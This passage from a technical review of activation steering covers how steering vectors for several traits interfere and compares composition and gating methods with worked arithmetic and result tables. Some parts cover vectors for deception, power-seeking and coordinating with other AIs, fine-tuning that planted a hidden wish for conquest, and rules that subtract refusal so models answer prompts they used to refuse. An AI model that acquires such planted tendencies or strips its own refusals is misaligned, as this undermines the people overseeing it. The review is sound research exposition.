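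These percentages are the best results from a search over layers and strengths, and the second behaviour appeared only in limited ranges of both. The test set had ten questions per behaviour, so each percentage probably comes from only ten replies. Still, the comparison with the untrained model makes it unlikely that the effect is an accident of steering.

The researchers used fine-tuning to check how specific the connections are. Fine-tuning the model on an interest in quantum mechanics brought out the wish for conquest, while an interest in chemistry did so in only 10% of replies and an interest in artificial intelligence in none. The connections could also form a chain. Other documents described a character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. After fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of the relevant replies, though no document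 had mentioned that style and whisky together. If ordinary training text creates similar links, the geometry of two steering vectors won't reveal them.

### What a right angle shows

If two vectors at the same layer are perpendicular, adding one doesn't move the activation along the other at that layer. The vectors may therefore carry different information, such as different reasons for refusing. But later layers may still process both changes in the same way, and the behaviours may not be separate. Unrelated vectors are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a cosine similarity near 0 is weak evidence.

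Measuring behaviours directly can show that steering vectors have separate effects. In *PERSONA* (2026), a study of how trait vectors combine, steering towards nervousness raised a model's nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8, while carelessness, a correlated trait, rose only from 2.8 to 18.2. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) extends this measurement to 67 behaviours. It steers towards each at five strengths, within a range that keeps the text intact, has a judge model score every reply on all 67, and records how quickly each score changes with steering strength. Moving only one score is much stronger evidence that a vector is specific than being perpendicular to the other vectors.

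Another test is to remove what two vectors share and measure how much of their effect remains. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) examined directions that change how a model describes its own attitude to risk and directions that change the risks it takes. The behavioural directions kept 92–97% of their effect after the self-report directions were removed, which is good evidence that how cautious a model says it is and how cautiously it acts can change separately. Directions for different kinds of self-report overlapped more, and kept only about two-thirds of their effects once the shared part was removed. Comparing vectors in pairs can miss such overlap, because an effect that survives the removal of any one group of directions may still depend on the other groups together.

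## Steering several traits at the same time

Most uses of a language model call for more than one trait. The customer-service assistant from the first section should be cheerful, formal and brief in the same reply. The simplest method is to compute one steering vector per trait and add them all. But vectors for different traits can push a model towards the same behaviour, as Yap's agent experiments showed, so a vector may not produce its intended trait when combined with others. Researchers have combined up to five traits. Usually each extra trait weakens the others or makes the text worse, and simple geometry partly explains why.

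### How added vectors interfere

Suppose the vectors for cheerfulness (u) and informality (v) both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5, and a developer adds each at a steering strength of 4. The total push towards cheerfulness is the dot product of everything added with u:

(4u + 4v) · u = 4 + 4 × 0.5 = 6

The informality vector adds 2 to the 4 the developer intended for cheerfulness, so the model gets 50% more cheerfulness than intended, and the same happens to informality. If the second trait is instead formality, whose vector has a cosine similarity of −0.5 with the cheerfulness vector, the total is 4 − 2 = 2, and each vector cancels half of the other's intended effect.

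Steering vectors for different traits can overlap. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured a cosine similarity of 0.46 between the vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone in a small Llama model, and −0.45 between those for a concise and an expert tone.

A common remedy is to make v perpendicular to u by subtracting the part that lies along u. In the example this gives v′ = v − 0.5u. Adding 4u + 4v′ pushes the activation by exactly 4 along u. Along v, however, u still contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 and v′ contributes 4 × 0.75 = 3, which makes 5. The two traits no longer get the same push, and the imbalance is worse when the vectors oppose each other:

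| Vectors added | Cosine similarity of u and v | Push along u | Push along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4u + 4v | 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 4u + 4v | −0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4u + 4v′ | 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4u + 4v′ | −0.5 | 4 | 1 |

The developer could instead adjust the strengths. To push the activation by 4 along each trait, they would need a strength of about 2.7 for each vector if the cosine similarity is 0.5, but 8 if it is −0.5. The total change to the activation then has a length of 4.6 for the overlapping traits and 8 for the opposing ones, and large changes ruin the text.

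Even when the vectors are perpendicular, the total change grows with each one added. Four unit-length vectors, each at a strength of 4, add up to a change of length 8, twice that of a single vector, so the developer has to halve every strength to keep the total at 4. Raw difference-in-means vectors also differ in length, by a factor of up to 2.8 at one layer of the model Ghasemi and colleagues examined, so the same strength can push one trait much harder than another.

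This arithmetic describes only the layer where steering happens, and later layers may combine the changes differently. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, therefore measured behaviour. They steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 traits, including humour, anger and sycophancy, and compared each trait's score with the highest it had reached when steered alone. They called a pair constructive if both traits still scored at least 50 and neither lost more than 20 points. In a dominant pair, one trait scored at least 50 while the other lost more than 20 points. In a destructive pair, both lost more than 20 points.

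Some pairs of traits that the model shows only under steering collapsed when combined. None of the 51 pairs that included a default, a trait the model already shows strongly without steering, did so. This difference is partly due to the definitions. A default scores at least 70 without steering and gains at most 10 points from its vector, so it counts as lost only if the combination pushes it well below its normal level. Zeng and colleagues also used the highest strength they had tried (2.5) for both vectors in every pair, which doubles the disturbance, and weaker steering might have prevented some of the collapses.

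### Thirty-six writing styles

The largest test on practical writing is *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. Its traits come from a benchmark in which imaginary users each want summaries or emails written in a particular way. One wants news summaries broken into steps, with similes, ampersands and the style of a children's book. The researchers built a difference-in-means vector for each of 36 preferences in two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, from replies the models had written with and without the trait. For each vector, they tried two layers and strengths of roughly 1 to 5, and chose the setting with the highest trait score among those with average coherence of at least 75.

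Even when applied alone at their best settings, some vectors barely produced their trait or made the text incoherent. When steering failed, Qwen tended to become incoherent and Llama tended to miss the trait. Bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis ranked among the ten most effective traits on both models. Rhyme, screenplay format, tweet style, question-and-answer format, conditional sentences and third-person narration ranked among the ten least effective on both. Emojis worked well only on Qwen, and words that imitate sounds worked well only on Llama.

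According to the researchers, the successful traits worked because they resemble what these models often write anyway and because they affect the whole reply, while rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines. This fits the earlier conjecture that a constant vector suits traits that any sentence can show. Rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis are exceptions, since each belongs at only a few points in a reply. Capital letters steered poorly in the 50-behaviour study, but the task there was to write everything in capitals. Capitalising a few words for effect may need less precision, because the model is free to choose where.

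The researchers then tested whether vectors derived from short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, would transfer when the models wrote 125 summaries and 100 emails. Many traits changed substantially in strength. More traits weakened in summaries than in emails, possibly because summaries are impersonal and leave less room for style. Headers and second-person narration transferred badly on both models, but tweet style, one of the weakest traits on the original questions, became much stronger.

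The size of these changes is uncertain because the researchers also changed the judge. GPT-4.1-mini scored the original questions from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2 on a five-point scale, with a different prompt. A trait could seem to weaken because the second judge scored it more strictly. The researchers acknowledge that performance depends on both the task and the judge. Still, a developer who tunes a vector on general questions can't assume it will work equally well on the intended task.

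### Five ways to combine two vectors

The same study then tested five ways of steering with two vectors at once. It returned to the original kind of question and the original judge so that transfer would not affect the comparison.

The perpendicular method removes the part of one vector that lies along the other, as in the worked example, and adds both vectors at their tuned strengths. The separate-layers method applies each vector at its own best layer. The tuned mean multiplies each vector by its tuned strength and takes the average. The last method scales both vectors to length 1, averages them and multiplies the result by one shared strength. The researchers ran it at layers 16 and 20, which makes five conditions. The table shows the coherence of the text and how far the average trait score fell below the score for steering with one vector.

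| Method | Qwen: change in trait score | Qwen: coherence | Llama: change in trait score | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Separate layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Equal lengths, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Equal lengths, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points of trait expression. The perpendicular method on Llama lost the least, but its coherence was only 56. The researchers had aimed for 75 when they tuned each vector alone, though some vectors missed that target even then.

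Only the equal-lengths method at layer 20 kept coherence above 75 on both models with a moderate loss of expression. But it left the traits unbalanced, with average scores of 63.0 and 49.7 on Qwen and 55.8 and 42.6 on Llama, evidently because some traits need more strength than others.

When two traits had different best layers, the perpendicular method and the tuned mean both defaulted to using separate layers. The first three rows of the table therefore share some of their results, and differ only because of pairs with the same best layer. This makes the comparison weak evidence about whether removing the overlap between vectors helps.

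The equal-lengths method is probably highly coherent because it steers more weakly. Its shared strength was about twice the average length of the steering vectors at that layer. Averaging two vectors halves each one's contribution, so each adds about as much as an ordinary vector at a strength of 1, the lowest strength the researchers tried for single traits.

The final test combined up to four traits on the summaries and emails. Trait expression fell with each added trait under every method. With four traits, most methods scored zero or below, meaning the judge rated the requested styles as absent or contradicted. The benchmark groups compatible preferences, so conflicts in meaning between the traits are unlikely to be the main cause of the decline.

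Dilution is a better explanation for some of the methods. If the vectors share a fixed total strength, each of four vectors gets half the push it would get in a pair. Coherence should then rise as the traits disappear, and it did. The researchers suggest raising the strength as the number of traits grows, but it would then need retuning for every new combination. The methods that kept each vector at full strength didn't dilute the traits, but their text became incoherent. The arithmetic predicts both problems, and no method in the study avoided both.

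*Steering Clear*, the study on artificial data, suggests that adding a fixed vector is itself also part of the problem. It compared fixed vectors with more flexible adapters, which transform an activation instead of shifting it by a constant amount. Fixed vectors did worse as the number of steered attributes grew and as each attribute could take more values. The adapters lost accuracy only when training data was scarce, and in that case fixed vectors usually did better regardless of task complexity. The study did not test a language model, and it left out overlapping features and features that vary by degree, both of which would matter for a trait like formality. Still, it predicts that better ways of steering several traits will need more data or training.

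### Changing the coordinates

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, keep the fixed directions and change how they measure an activation. Any activation h can be written as

h = r + z₁u + z₂v

where r is perpendicular to both u and v. The numbers z₁ and z₂ are coordinates, one per trait. As long as u and v don't point along the same line, changing z₁ leaves z₂ alone, even if the vectors overlap heavily. The vectors for coordinating with other AIs and for seeking power, for example, had a correlation of 0.87.

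Their main example is a therapy assistant that should be warm without being sycophantic. On Llama 2 7B Chat, they scored both traits under several kinds of steering:

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, new coordinates, adding | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, new coordinates, setting | 51.5 | 43.0 |

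Steering against sycophancy lowered the model's warmth by 35 points, while the warmth vector raised it by only 4.5. When the two vectors were simply added together, the resulting warmth was almost exactly the baseline plus their separate effects (61.5 − 35 + 4.5 = 31). The vectors therefore did not interfere with each other in any complicated way, and the warmth vector was just too weak to undo the sycophancy vector's large side effect.

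With the new coordinates, the model regained 12 or 13 points of warmth at the same level of sycophancy, but its warmth remained well below the unsteered score. Ogasawara and colleagues think part of the remaining loss comes from a real connection between the traits, because some of what people see as warmth is agreement.

It is less clear why the method works. Adding 4 to z₁ and converting back gives h + 4u, which is ordinary steering, so a change of coordinates can't by itself improve on adding vectors. The gain in the fifth row must come from different steering strengths. To set these, the method finds the range over which more steering steadily produces more of each trait, and relabels the ends of that range as −1 and 1. For the power vector, this range ran from about −0.6 to 0.5, and beyond 0.5 the trait weakened.

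The version in the last row sets each coordinate to a target value instead of adding to it. If the target is 3, an activation at 1 moves up by 2 and an activation at 5 moves down by 2, so the method can't overshoot on text that already shows the trait. The coordinates do matter here, because setting one trait would otherwise change the value just set for the other. Setting was only one point better than adding in this example, so most of the improvement seems to come from choosing good strengths.

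### Steering only the words that need it

Another way to reduce interference is to avoid applying every vector to every token. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, introduced MAT-Steer, which gives each trait t its own vector vₜ and its own gate:

h′ = h + Σ Gₜ(h) vₜ, with Gₜ(h) = σ(wₜ · h + bₜ)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so each gate controls how much of its vector reaches a given token. In a question about how immigration has "harmed" the job market, the gate for bias should open at "harmed" and stay almost closed at "the".

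Training adjusts the gates and vectors together to make the steered activations of undesirable replies follow the same distribution as the activations of desirable ones. Three penalties limit interference. One discourages the gates from opening on activations that are already desirable, and another keeps most gates closed on the rest, so that few vectors act on the same token. The third grows with the squared cosine similarity between the vectors, which pushes them towards being perpendicular without requiring it. MAT-Steer also rescales each steered activation to its original length.

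Nguyen and colleagues trained it for truthfulness, low toxicity and low bias at once on Llama-3.1-8B, and measured accuracy on a multiple-choice test for each:

| Method | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 49.91 | 48.10 | 51.77 |
| Examples in the prompt | 55.32 | 51.26 | 56.46 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA (better of two kinds) | 56.10 | 55.94 | 57.51 |
| Strongest earlier steering method overall | 58.63 | 54.08 | 58.14 |
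| MAT-Steer | 61.94 | 57.59 | 60.32 |

The gates worked as intended on a separate set of texts. The toxicity gate averaged 0.61 on toxic sentences and 0.08 on neutral ones, while the gates for the other traits stayed near 0.14 on toxic sentences.

Removing parts of the method also showed which of them mattered for truthfulness. Without the penalty on overlapping vectors, accuracy fell from 61.94% to 59.69%. It fell further, to 58.08%, without the penalty that keeps most gates closed, and to 57.37% without the one that protects activations that are already desirable. Steering fewer tokens therefore helped more than making the vectors perpendicular, at least on this test.

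These results show that three vectors can act in one model without undoing each other's benefits, but not that a single reply can have all three qualities, because each test measures only one. Nguyen and colleagues came closer to testing this by having GPT-4o score open-ended writing for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. MAT-Steer's replies had a higher average score than those of the strongest earlier steering method in 55.8% of comparisons, though a higher average can hide a loss in one of the qualities.

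### Letting a classifier choose the direction

MAT-Steer still adds fixed directions, even though the gates vary their strength. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, dropped the fixed direction as well. Their method, K-Steering, trains a small neural network to recognise from an activation which traits a reply shows, such as a casual or a cautious tone. To steer, it calculates how to change the current activation so that the classifier's scores for the wanted traits rise fastest:

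h′ = h − α∇L(h)

L is low when the classifier scores the wanted traits high and the unwanted ones low, and ∇L(h) is the direction in which L increases fastest at h. Because the classifier is non-linear, this direction can differ between activations. To make a reply both casual and cautious, K-Steering can in principle move towards activations that the classifier associates with both tones, even if these don't lie along the sum of the casual and cautious vectors.

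Oozeer and colleagues tested K-Steering on six conversational tones and ten debating styles, with one, two or three traits at a time. They measured success as the average rise in the probability that a second classifier, at the model's last layer, assigned to the wanted traits. On the tones with OLMo-2-7B, K-Steering raised this probability by 0.37 for one trait, 0.21 for two and 0.09 for three, while averaged difference-in-means vectors raised it by 0.11, 0.13 and 0.04. K-Steering did better in almost every condition, but its lead shrank with each extra trait, and with three traits neither method had much effect.

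The measure also favours K-Steering. The second classifier was designed and trained in the same way as the one that steers, though on a different layer and separate data, so both may respond to the same superficial signs of a tone. To check, the researchers took the 15 cases where the classifier measured the largest difference between the two methods and had a judge model compare the replies. The judge agreed with the classifier in 10 cases overall and in eight of the ten with one or two traits, but with three traits it preferred the replies from averaged vectors in three of the five cases.

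### Rotating instead of adding

ORBIT, the method of Ghasemi and colleagues, needs no training beyond the usual contrast sets. Adding vectors changes an activation's length as well as its direction, so ORBIT rotates the activation instead. It first builds the subspace that contains the main directions for all the traits. It then rotates the part of each activation inside this subspace and leaves the rest unchanged.

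Suppose two traits have perpendicular directions, and the part of an activation in the subspace they span is (−3, −4), which points away from both traits. ORBIT measures how far the activation points away from each trait, here 3 and 4, and uses these numbers as weights for a target direction, (3, 4). It then rotates this part of the activation to the target direction while keeping its length of 5, which gives (3, 4). The trait that the activation pointed away from more gets the larger share of the correction. If the activation already points towards both traits, ORBIT leaves it unchanged. An optional step after the rotation adds a small push to activations that have only a small part in the subspace to rotate.

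Ghasemi and colleagues tested ORBIT on five tones and on five dispositions (deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy). A judge model scored each wanted trait from 0 to 10. These are the average scores with three traits at once:

| Traits | Model | Unsteered | Added vectors | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositions | Llama-3.2-3B | 1.92 | 2.33 | 1.92 | 3.75 |
| Dispositions | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.79 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 3.18 |
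| Dispositions | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.86 | 2.21 | 1.85 | 3.83 |
| Tones | Llama-3.2-3B | 5.22 | 5.49 | 4.96 | 5.79 |
| Tones | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.21 | 5.62 | 5.24 | 5.59 |
| Tones | Llama-3.1-8B | 5.16 | 5.74 | 4.88 | 5.65 |

On dispositions, ORBIT scored far higher than the other methods, and coherence fell only slightly, from about 93 without steering to between 88 and 90. But its score was still below 4 out of 10, so the replies showed the wanted dispositions only weakly. On tones, no method gained more than 0.6 points, and adding vectors did slightly better than ORBIT on two of the three models.

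An average can hide the most important failure here, when one trait grows and another shrinks. Ghasemi and colleagues also report a geometric gain, which is positive only if every wanted trait improves. If two traits change by 4 and 1 points, the gain is √(4 × 1) = 2. If they change by 4 and −1, it is −2, although the average still rises by 1.5. ORBIT's gain was positive in all 18 combinations of model, trait set and number of traits, while the other two methods' gains were often negative or nearly zero. With three tones, ORBIT's gain was only 0.02, 0.59 and 0.24 on the three models. Individual replies also did not always improve every wanted trait. With two dispositions on Llama-3.2-3B, ORBIT improved 57% of the wanted traits in an average reply and K-Steering 17%.

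ORBIT's lead may not come from rotation alone. ORBIT acts at every layer, while the other methods act at only a few because repeated additions soon ruin the text. Ghasemi and colleagues think that preserving the activation's length lets ORBIT steer at every layer, and that this is why it moves resistant traits such as deception. A test that rotates at only one layer would show how much of the gain comes from rotation itself.

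Vectors can also interfere because each one is built from unshifted activations but may be applied to activations that earlier vectors have already shifted. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trains each new vector on activations that include the earlier shifts. Without this step, far fewer attempts produced the full combination of personality traits, which suggests that a vector built in isolation is not the best one to use alongside others.

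### A reply that is both German and brief

Adding each vector at its own best layer did badly in the writing-style study, but Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* that it can work with the right layers and strengths. They steered two Llama and two Qwen models, from 8 to 70 billion parameters, to answer English questions briefly and in another language. The language vector worked best in an early layer and the conciseness vector nearer the middle.

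To score a combination, they measured how often the reply was in the right language, how much shorter it was than the unsteered reply and how relevant it was to the question, then took the harmonic mean of the three. One low score lowers the harmonic mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.67 but a harmonic mean of 0.42.

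Each vector worked alone, but together they generally worked less well than asking the model for a brief answer in the target language. Results also varied widely between languages. Qwen2.5-14B did best, with high scores for most languages, and the smallest Llama did worst.

Kang and colleagues conjecture that vectors combine well when they are nearly perpendicular. The language and conciseness vectors are close to perpendicular in most layers but overlap slightly in the late ones. The overlap was larger for languages whose text takes more tokens, so it may reflect text length more than anything the two traits share. The vectors also act at different layers, so the cosine similarity between them means less. The conjecture fits the worked example, but the overlap seems too small to explain a large shortfall.

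One reply presented as a success shows how little the scores require. When asked in English how vaccinations protect people and what herd immunity is, the steered Llama answered in about a dozen words of faulty German that vaccines protect against infection, and left out herd immunity. The reply was in German, short and broadly relevant, but someone who wanted a brief answer in German would expect it to cover both parts of the question.

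### One direction for a joint target

All of these methods start with separate traits and try to combine them. Another approach is to extract one vector from examples that show both traits. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with eight personality functions from the psychologist Carl Jung, such as introverted thinking (a concern with logical consistency) and extraverted intuition (exploring possibilities). Psychologists dispute Jung's scheme, and the researchers use it only as a set of labels.

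Zai and colleagues had a model write self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters, including King Claudius and Aladdin. The models under study then played each character and filled in a questionnaire that scored each function. To find the vector for one function, the researchers asked the ten highest-scoring and the ten lowest-scoring characters five open questions and took the difference between the two groups' mean activations. For a joint target, they did the same with characters ranked by the sum of two scores.

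They then tested whether the joint vector is a combination of the two single ones. For each of twelve pairs, they looked for the weights w₁ and w₂ that bring w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ as close as possible to the joint vector u₁₂, and measured the length of what was left over, the residual. The joint vector has length 1, so a residual of 0 means that the single vectors explain it completely. The average residuals were:

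| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two matching functions | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Two unrelated functions | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Random noise instead of a joint vector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A residual of 0.38 on Llama means that the single vectors miss about 14% of the joint vector's squared length, not 38%. The fitted sum of the single vectors is at right angles to the residual, so by Pythagoras' theorem their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the joint vector, which is 1. The share missed is therefore the square of the residual. For unrelated functions, it is about 59%. The fitted sum and the joint vector have a cosine similarity of about 0.92 on Llama, so for most pairs they point in nearly the same direction.

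Residuals varied widely between pairs. On Llama, introverted intuition with extraverted thinking left a residual of 0.24 (6% of squared length), while introverted sensing with extraverted intuition left 0.65 (42%). The second pair fitted worst on all three models, so its joint examples contained something absent from both single vectors. Gemma's low residuals are weaker evidence than they look, because its function vectors resemble each other more and so even unrelated functions fit fairly well. In half of Gemma's pairs, one of the two weights was also 0.15 or less, so the joint vector was almost a copy of one function's vector.

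This may result from ranking characters by the sum of two scores. A character with scores of 95 and 60 ranks above one with 75 and 75, so the top ten can consist mostly of characters who are extreme in one function. A joint vector built from them would represent one trait more strongly than the mixture. Ranking by the lower of the two scores would avoid this.

On Llama, steering with the joint vector for introverted thinking and extraverted intuition moved both scores together. But Zai and colleagues did not steer with the fitted sum, so it is unknown whether it would produce the same behaviour or whether the missing 14% contains something essential. The scores come from the steered model's own questionnaire answers, and a model that rates itself as more logical and more imaginative may not write that way. The models' unsteered scores were already high, mostly between 70 and 90 out of 100.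 When the researchers steered for single functions, no score rose by more than 10.8 points and most of the change was downward, so the study is better evidence about removing these functions than about adding them.

### Traits that rarely occur together

Extracting a joint vector requires examples that show both traits, and these are scarce for some combinations, such as Turner and colleagues' eloquent mathematician or a climate activist who supports nuclear power. In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) call a persona like the activist incongruous because one of the person's views is unlikely given the others.

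They used survey answers from the American Trends Panel. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters read a respondent's background and predicted that person's answers to further questions. With only the background in the prompt, the models were right 27% to 29% of the time on average across seven topics. On politics, all three scored 13.8%. This suggests that the models were giving the same stock answers and ignoring the person described, which matches the researchers' own account that models fall back on generic views.

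Their remedy raised average accuracy to between 38% and 41%. On politics, it brought Llama to 48.4% and Mistral to 47.2%. Qwen averaged 30.8%, with very large differences between runs. Accuracy on religion hardly improved for any model, and Llama's fell slightly. The method trains extra input vectors and a LoRA adapter on people's actual answers over several rounds, so it is closer to fine-tuning than to activation steering. The accuracy figures also pool typical and untypical people, so they don't show how much of the gain came from people with unusual combinations of views.

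The study is indirect evidence that two traits can be hard to steer together even when their vectors are perpendicular. A vector for "climate activist" would probably also bring out the views that activists in the training text usually hold, much as steering towards quantum mechanics made Hahm and colleagues' models express a wish for conquest. A second vector for supporting nuclear power would then have to counteract those views as well as express its own trait.

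## Behaviour that depends on the situation

Vectors for several traits interfere partly because each one acts on every word. This is also a problem for behaviours that follow a rule, such as the bank assistant's passcode rule from the first section. A maths tutor, for example, might have a rule to give up on problems that have no solution but not on those that do. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) tested this kind of rule by steering a small Qwen model towards abstaining. Without steering, the model abstained on about 1% of the solvable problems. At high steering strengths it abstained on roughly 60–80% of them, so the vector had made it more likely to abstain in general.

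### Why a constant vector acts everywhere

Without a gate, only the layers after the steered one can make a vector act differently in different situations. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced a refusal vector through those layers in three small models. An attention head's scores determine which earlier tokens it reads from, and its values determine what it copies from them. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that each head's value step turns the steering vector into the same output direction whatever the text is, and only the size of the output varies.

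They then tested whether steering works mainly through the attention scores or the values. Keeping all attention scores as they were in the unsteered model reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83% on average, while doing the same to the values reduced it by 64%. The refusal vector therefore hardly changes which tokens the model attends to. It mostly gives the model the same push on every prompt, which is why it also makes the model refuse harmless requests. The study covers only refusal, and vectors for other behaviours may act differently.

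### Adding a condition

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced the method that most later gates build on, which they call CAST. It uses two vectors. The behaviour vector is an ordinary steering vector, here for refusal. The condition vector, c, represents a kind of prompt. To compute it, they collect prompts that meet the condition and prompts that don't, average each prompt's activations over all its tokens, and take the main direction along which the results vary. The rule is then

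h′ = h + gαv, with g = 1 if sim(h, c) > θ and g = 0 otherwise

where θ is a threshold. The similarity is essentially the cosine similarity between h and c without its sign. A search over labelled examples chooses the layer, the threshold and whether the rule should apply above or below it. Once a prompt meets the condition, CAST adds the behaviour vector for the rest of the reply.

Suppose an assistant should refuse medical questions. Let c = (1, 2, 2), the refusal vector v = (0, 3, −1), the strength α = 2 and the threshold θ = 0.6. For simplicity, the check and the steering happen at the same layer.

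| Prompt | Activation | Similarity to c | Activation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What dose of ibuprofen is safe?" | (2, 1, 2) | 8/9 = 0.89 | (2, 7, 0) |
| "Name two countries that use the euro." | (2, 2, −1) | 4/9 = 0.44 | (2, 2, −1) |

The two activations and c each have length 3, so each similarity is the dot product divided by 9. Only the first prompt passes the threshold. Ordinary steering would also have moved the second activation, to (2, 8, −3). Similarly, one of the models Lee and colleagues tested refused the euro question when they added the refusal vector without a condition. With the condition it answered, although the first item it named was the European Union, which is not a country.

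Developers can combine such rules. The assistant can refuse prompts that are medical or legal if it has a second condition vector for legal questions, with its own threshold. Reversing the comparison makes it refuse everything that isn't medical, which keeps a health assistant on topic. This reversed rule also worked on topics that Lee and colleagues had left out when building the vectors, such as gambling and malware. Another rule can subtract the refusal vector, so the model answers some kinds of prompts it used to refuse. When rules that add refusal were used alongside rules that remove it, they partly conflicted, and the added refusals became less reliable.

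On 450 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts, conditional steering raised the refusal rates as follows:

| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

A gate's usefulness depends heavily on how rare its condition is. Most real requests are harmless, so even a small increase in refusals of harmless prompts matters. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the Hermes model would refuse about 0.6 more harmful requests and 14 more harmless ones per 1,000, based on the reported figures.

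### Gates that vary the strength

CAST either adds the whole vector or does nothing. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS; Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) replaces CAST's threshold with a probe, a simple classifier trained at each layer to tell 32 toxic sentences from 32 ordinary ones. The probe's output for the current token scales the steering strength, much as MAT-Steer's gates do. DSAS can scale any kind of steering, including the ordinary difference in means.

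They compared methods at the strength that reduced toxic output most without raising perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) by more than 5% or lowering a general knowledge score by more than 3%. The percentages of toxic output were:

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Constant difference-in-means vector | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
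| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| The same vector, scaled by a probe | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

Scaling helped on all three models, because a gate that leaves ordinary text alone lets the developer steer harder elsewhere without doing more damage. CAST, the yes-or-no gate, was less reliable, and on Gemma it did much worse than a vector with no gate.

*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) went further and gated each number in the activation separately. A fixed gate limits steering to numbers whose values reliably differ between toxic and ordinary examples. A second gate checks each number's current value at every step. If a number averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in ordinary text, with the same spread in both, the second gate lets the vector change a value of 1.6, which is more typical of toxic text, but not a value of 0.3, which is more typical of ordinary text.

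On Gemma 3 4B, 6.52% of the unsteered model's continuations were toxic. Probe scaling alone reduced this to 3.52%, and adding both gates reduced it to 0.48%, with similar limits on how much fluency and knowledge the model could lose. Most of the gain came from checking current values, which reduced toxicity to 1.26% without the fixed gate. The improvement was smaller on Qwen3 1.7B, from 4.06% with probe scaling to 2.32% with both gates. When the task was to stop the models mentioning things such as babies or balloons, the best variant on Gemma still left about half of the mentions.

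Toxicity is an easy case for a gate because the condition and the behaviour are nearly the same thing: the probe detects toxic text and the vector pushes away from it. In a rule such as "refuse if the question is about law", the condition and the behaviour are separate. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tried something closer to this, using bananas as a harmless stand-in for toxic content. They built the vector from sentences about bananas and a set of refusals. In their published examples, a story about an old man and his children continued normally, as intended. A prompt about a monkey eating bananas no longer led to text about bananas, but the models wrote about cheese, apples or a text file instead of refusing. The gate had detected the condition, but the vector had suppressed the old behaviour without producing the new one.

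### Learning the strength from examples

Scaling the steering strength with a probe doesn't always help. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) tested DSAS on 11 tasks, such as writing C++ code or answering positively, and found it no better than steering at a constant strength. They attribute this partly to its use of one overall strength for all layers. Their tests also called for the behaviour on every prompt, so there was little need to reduce steering on some of them.

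Their own method, CLAS, keeps the direction fixed and learns the strength directly:

h′ = h + (s · h + b)v

CLAS learns the vector s and the number b from example replies, as few as ten per task. Because s · h + b can be negative, CLAS can steer towards a behaviour in one place and away from it in another, which a constant strength can't do. In one demonstration, a Llama model filled in several fields of a structured output, and CLAS made the text in one field more positive and the text in the next more negative, and left a copied passage unchanged, all with one direction per layer. CLAS outperformed constant steering in nearly every combination of model and task. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) uses gates of the same form to combine several attributes.

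On several tasks, CLAS could still steer when Hsu and colleagues replaced the direction with a random one, though usually less well. A random direction carries no information about C++ or sentiment, so the learned strengths must have produced most of the effect in these cases. From the training examples, the gate learned both when to act and how to shape the behaviour by varying the push across tokens and layers.

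### A constant vector that obeys a trigger

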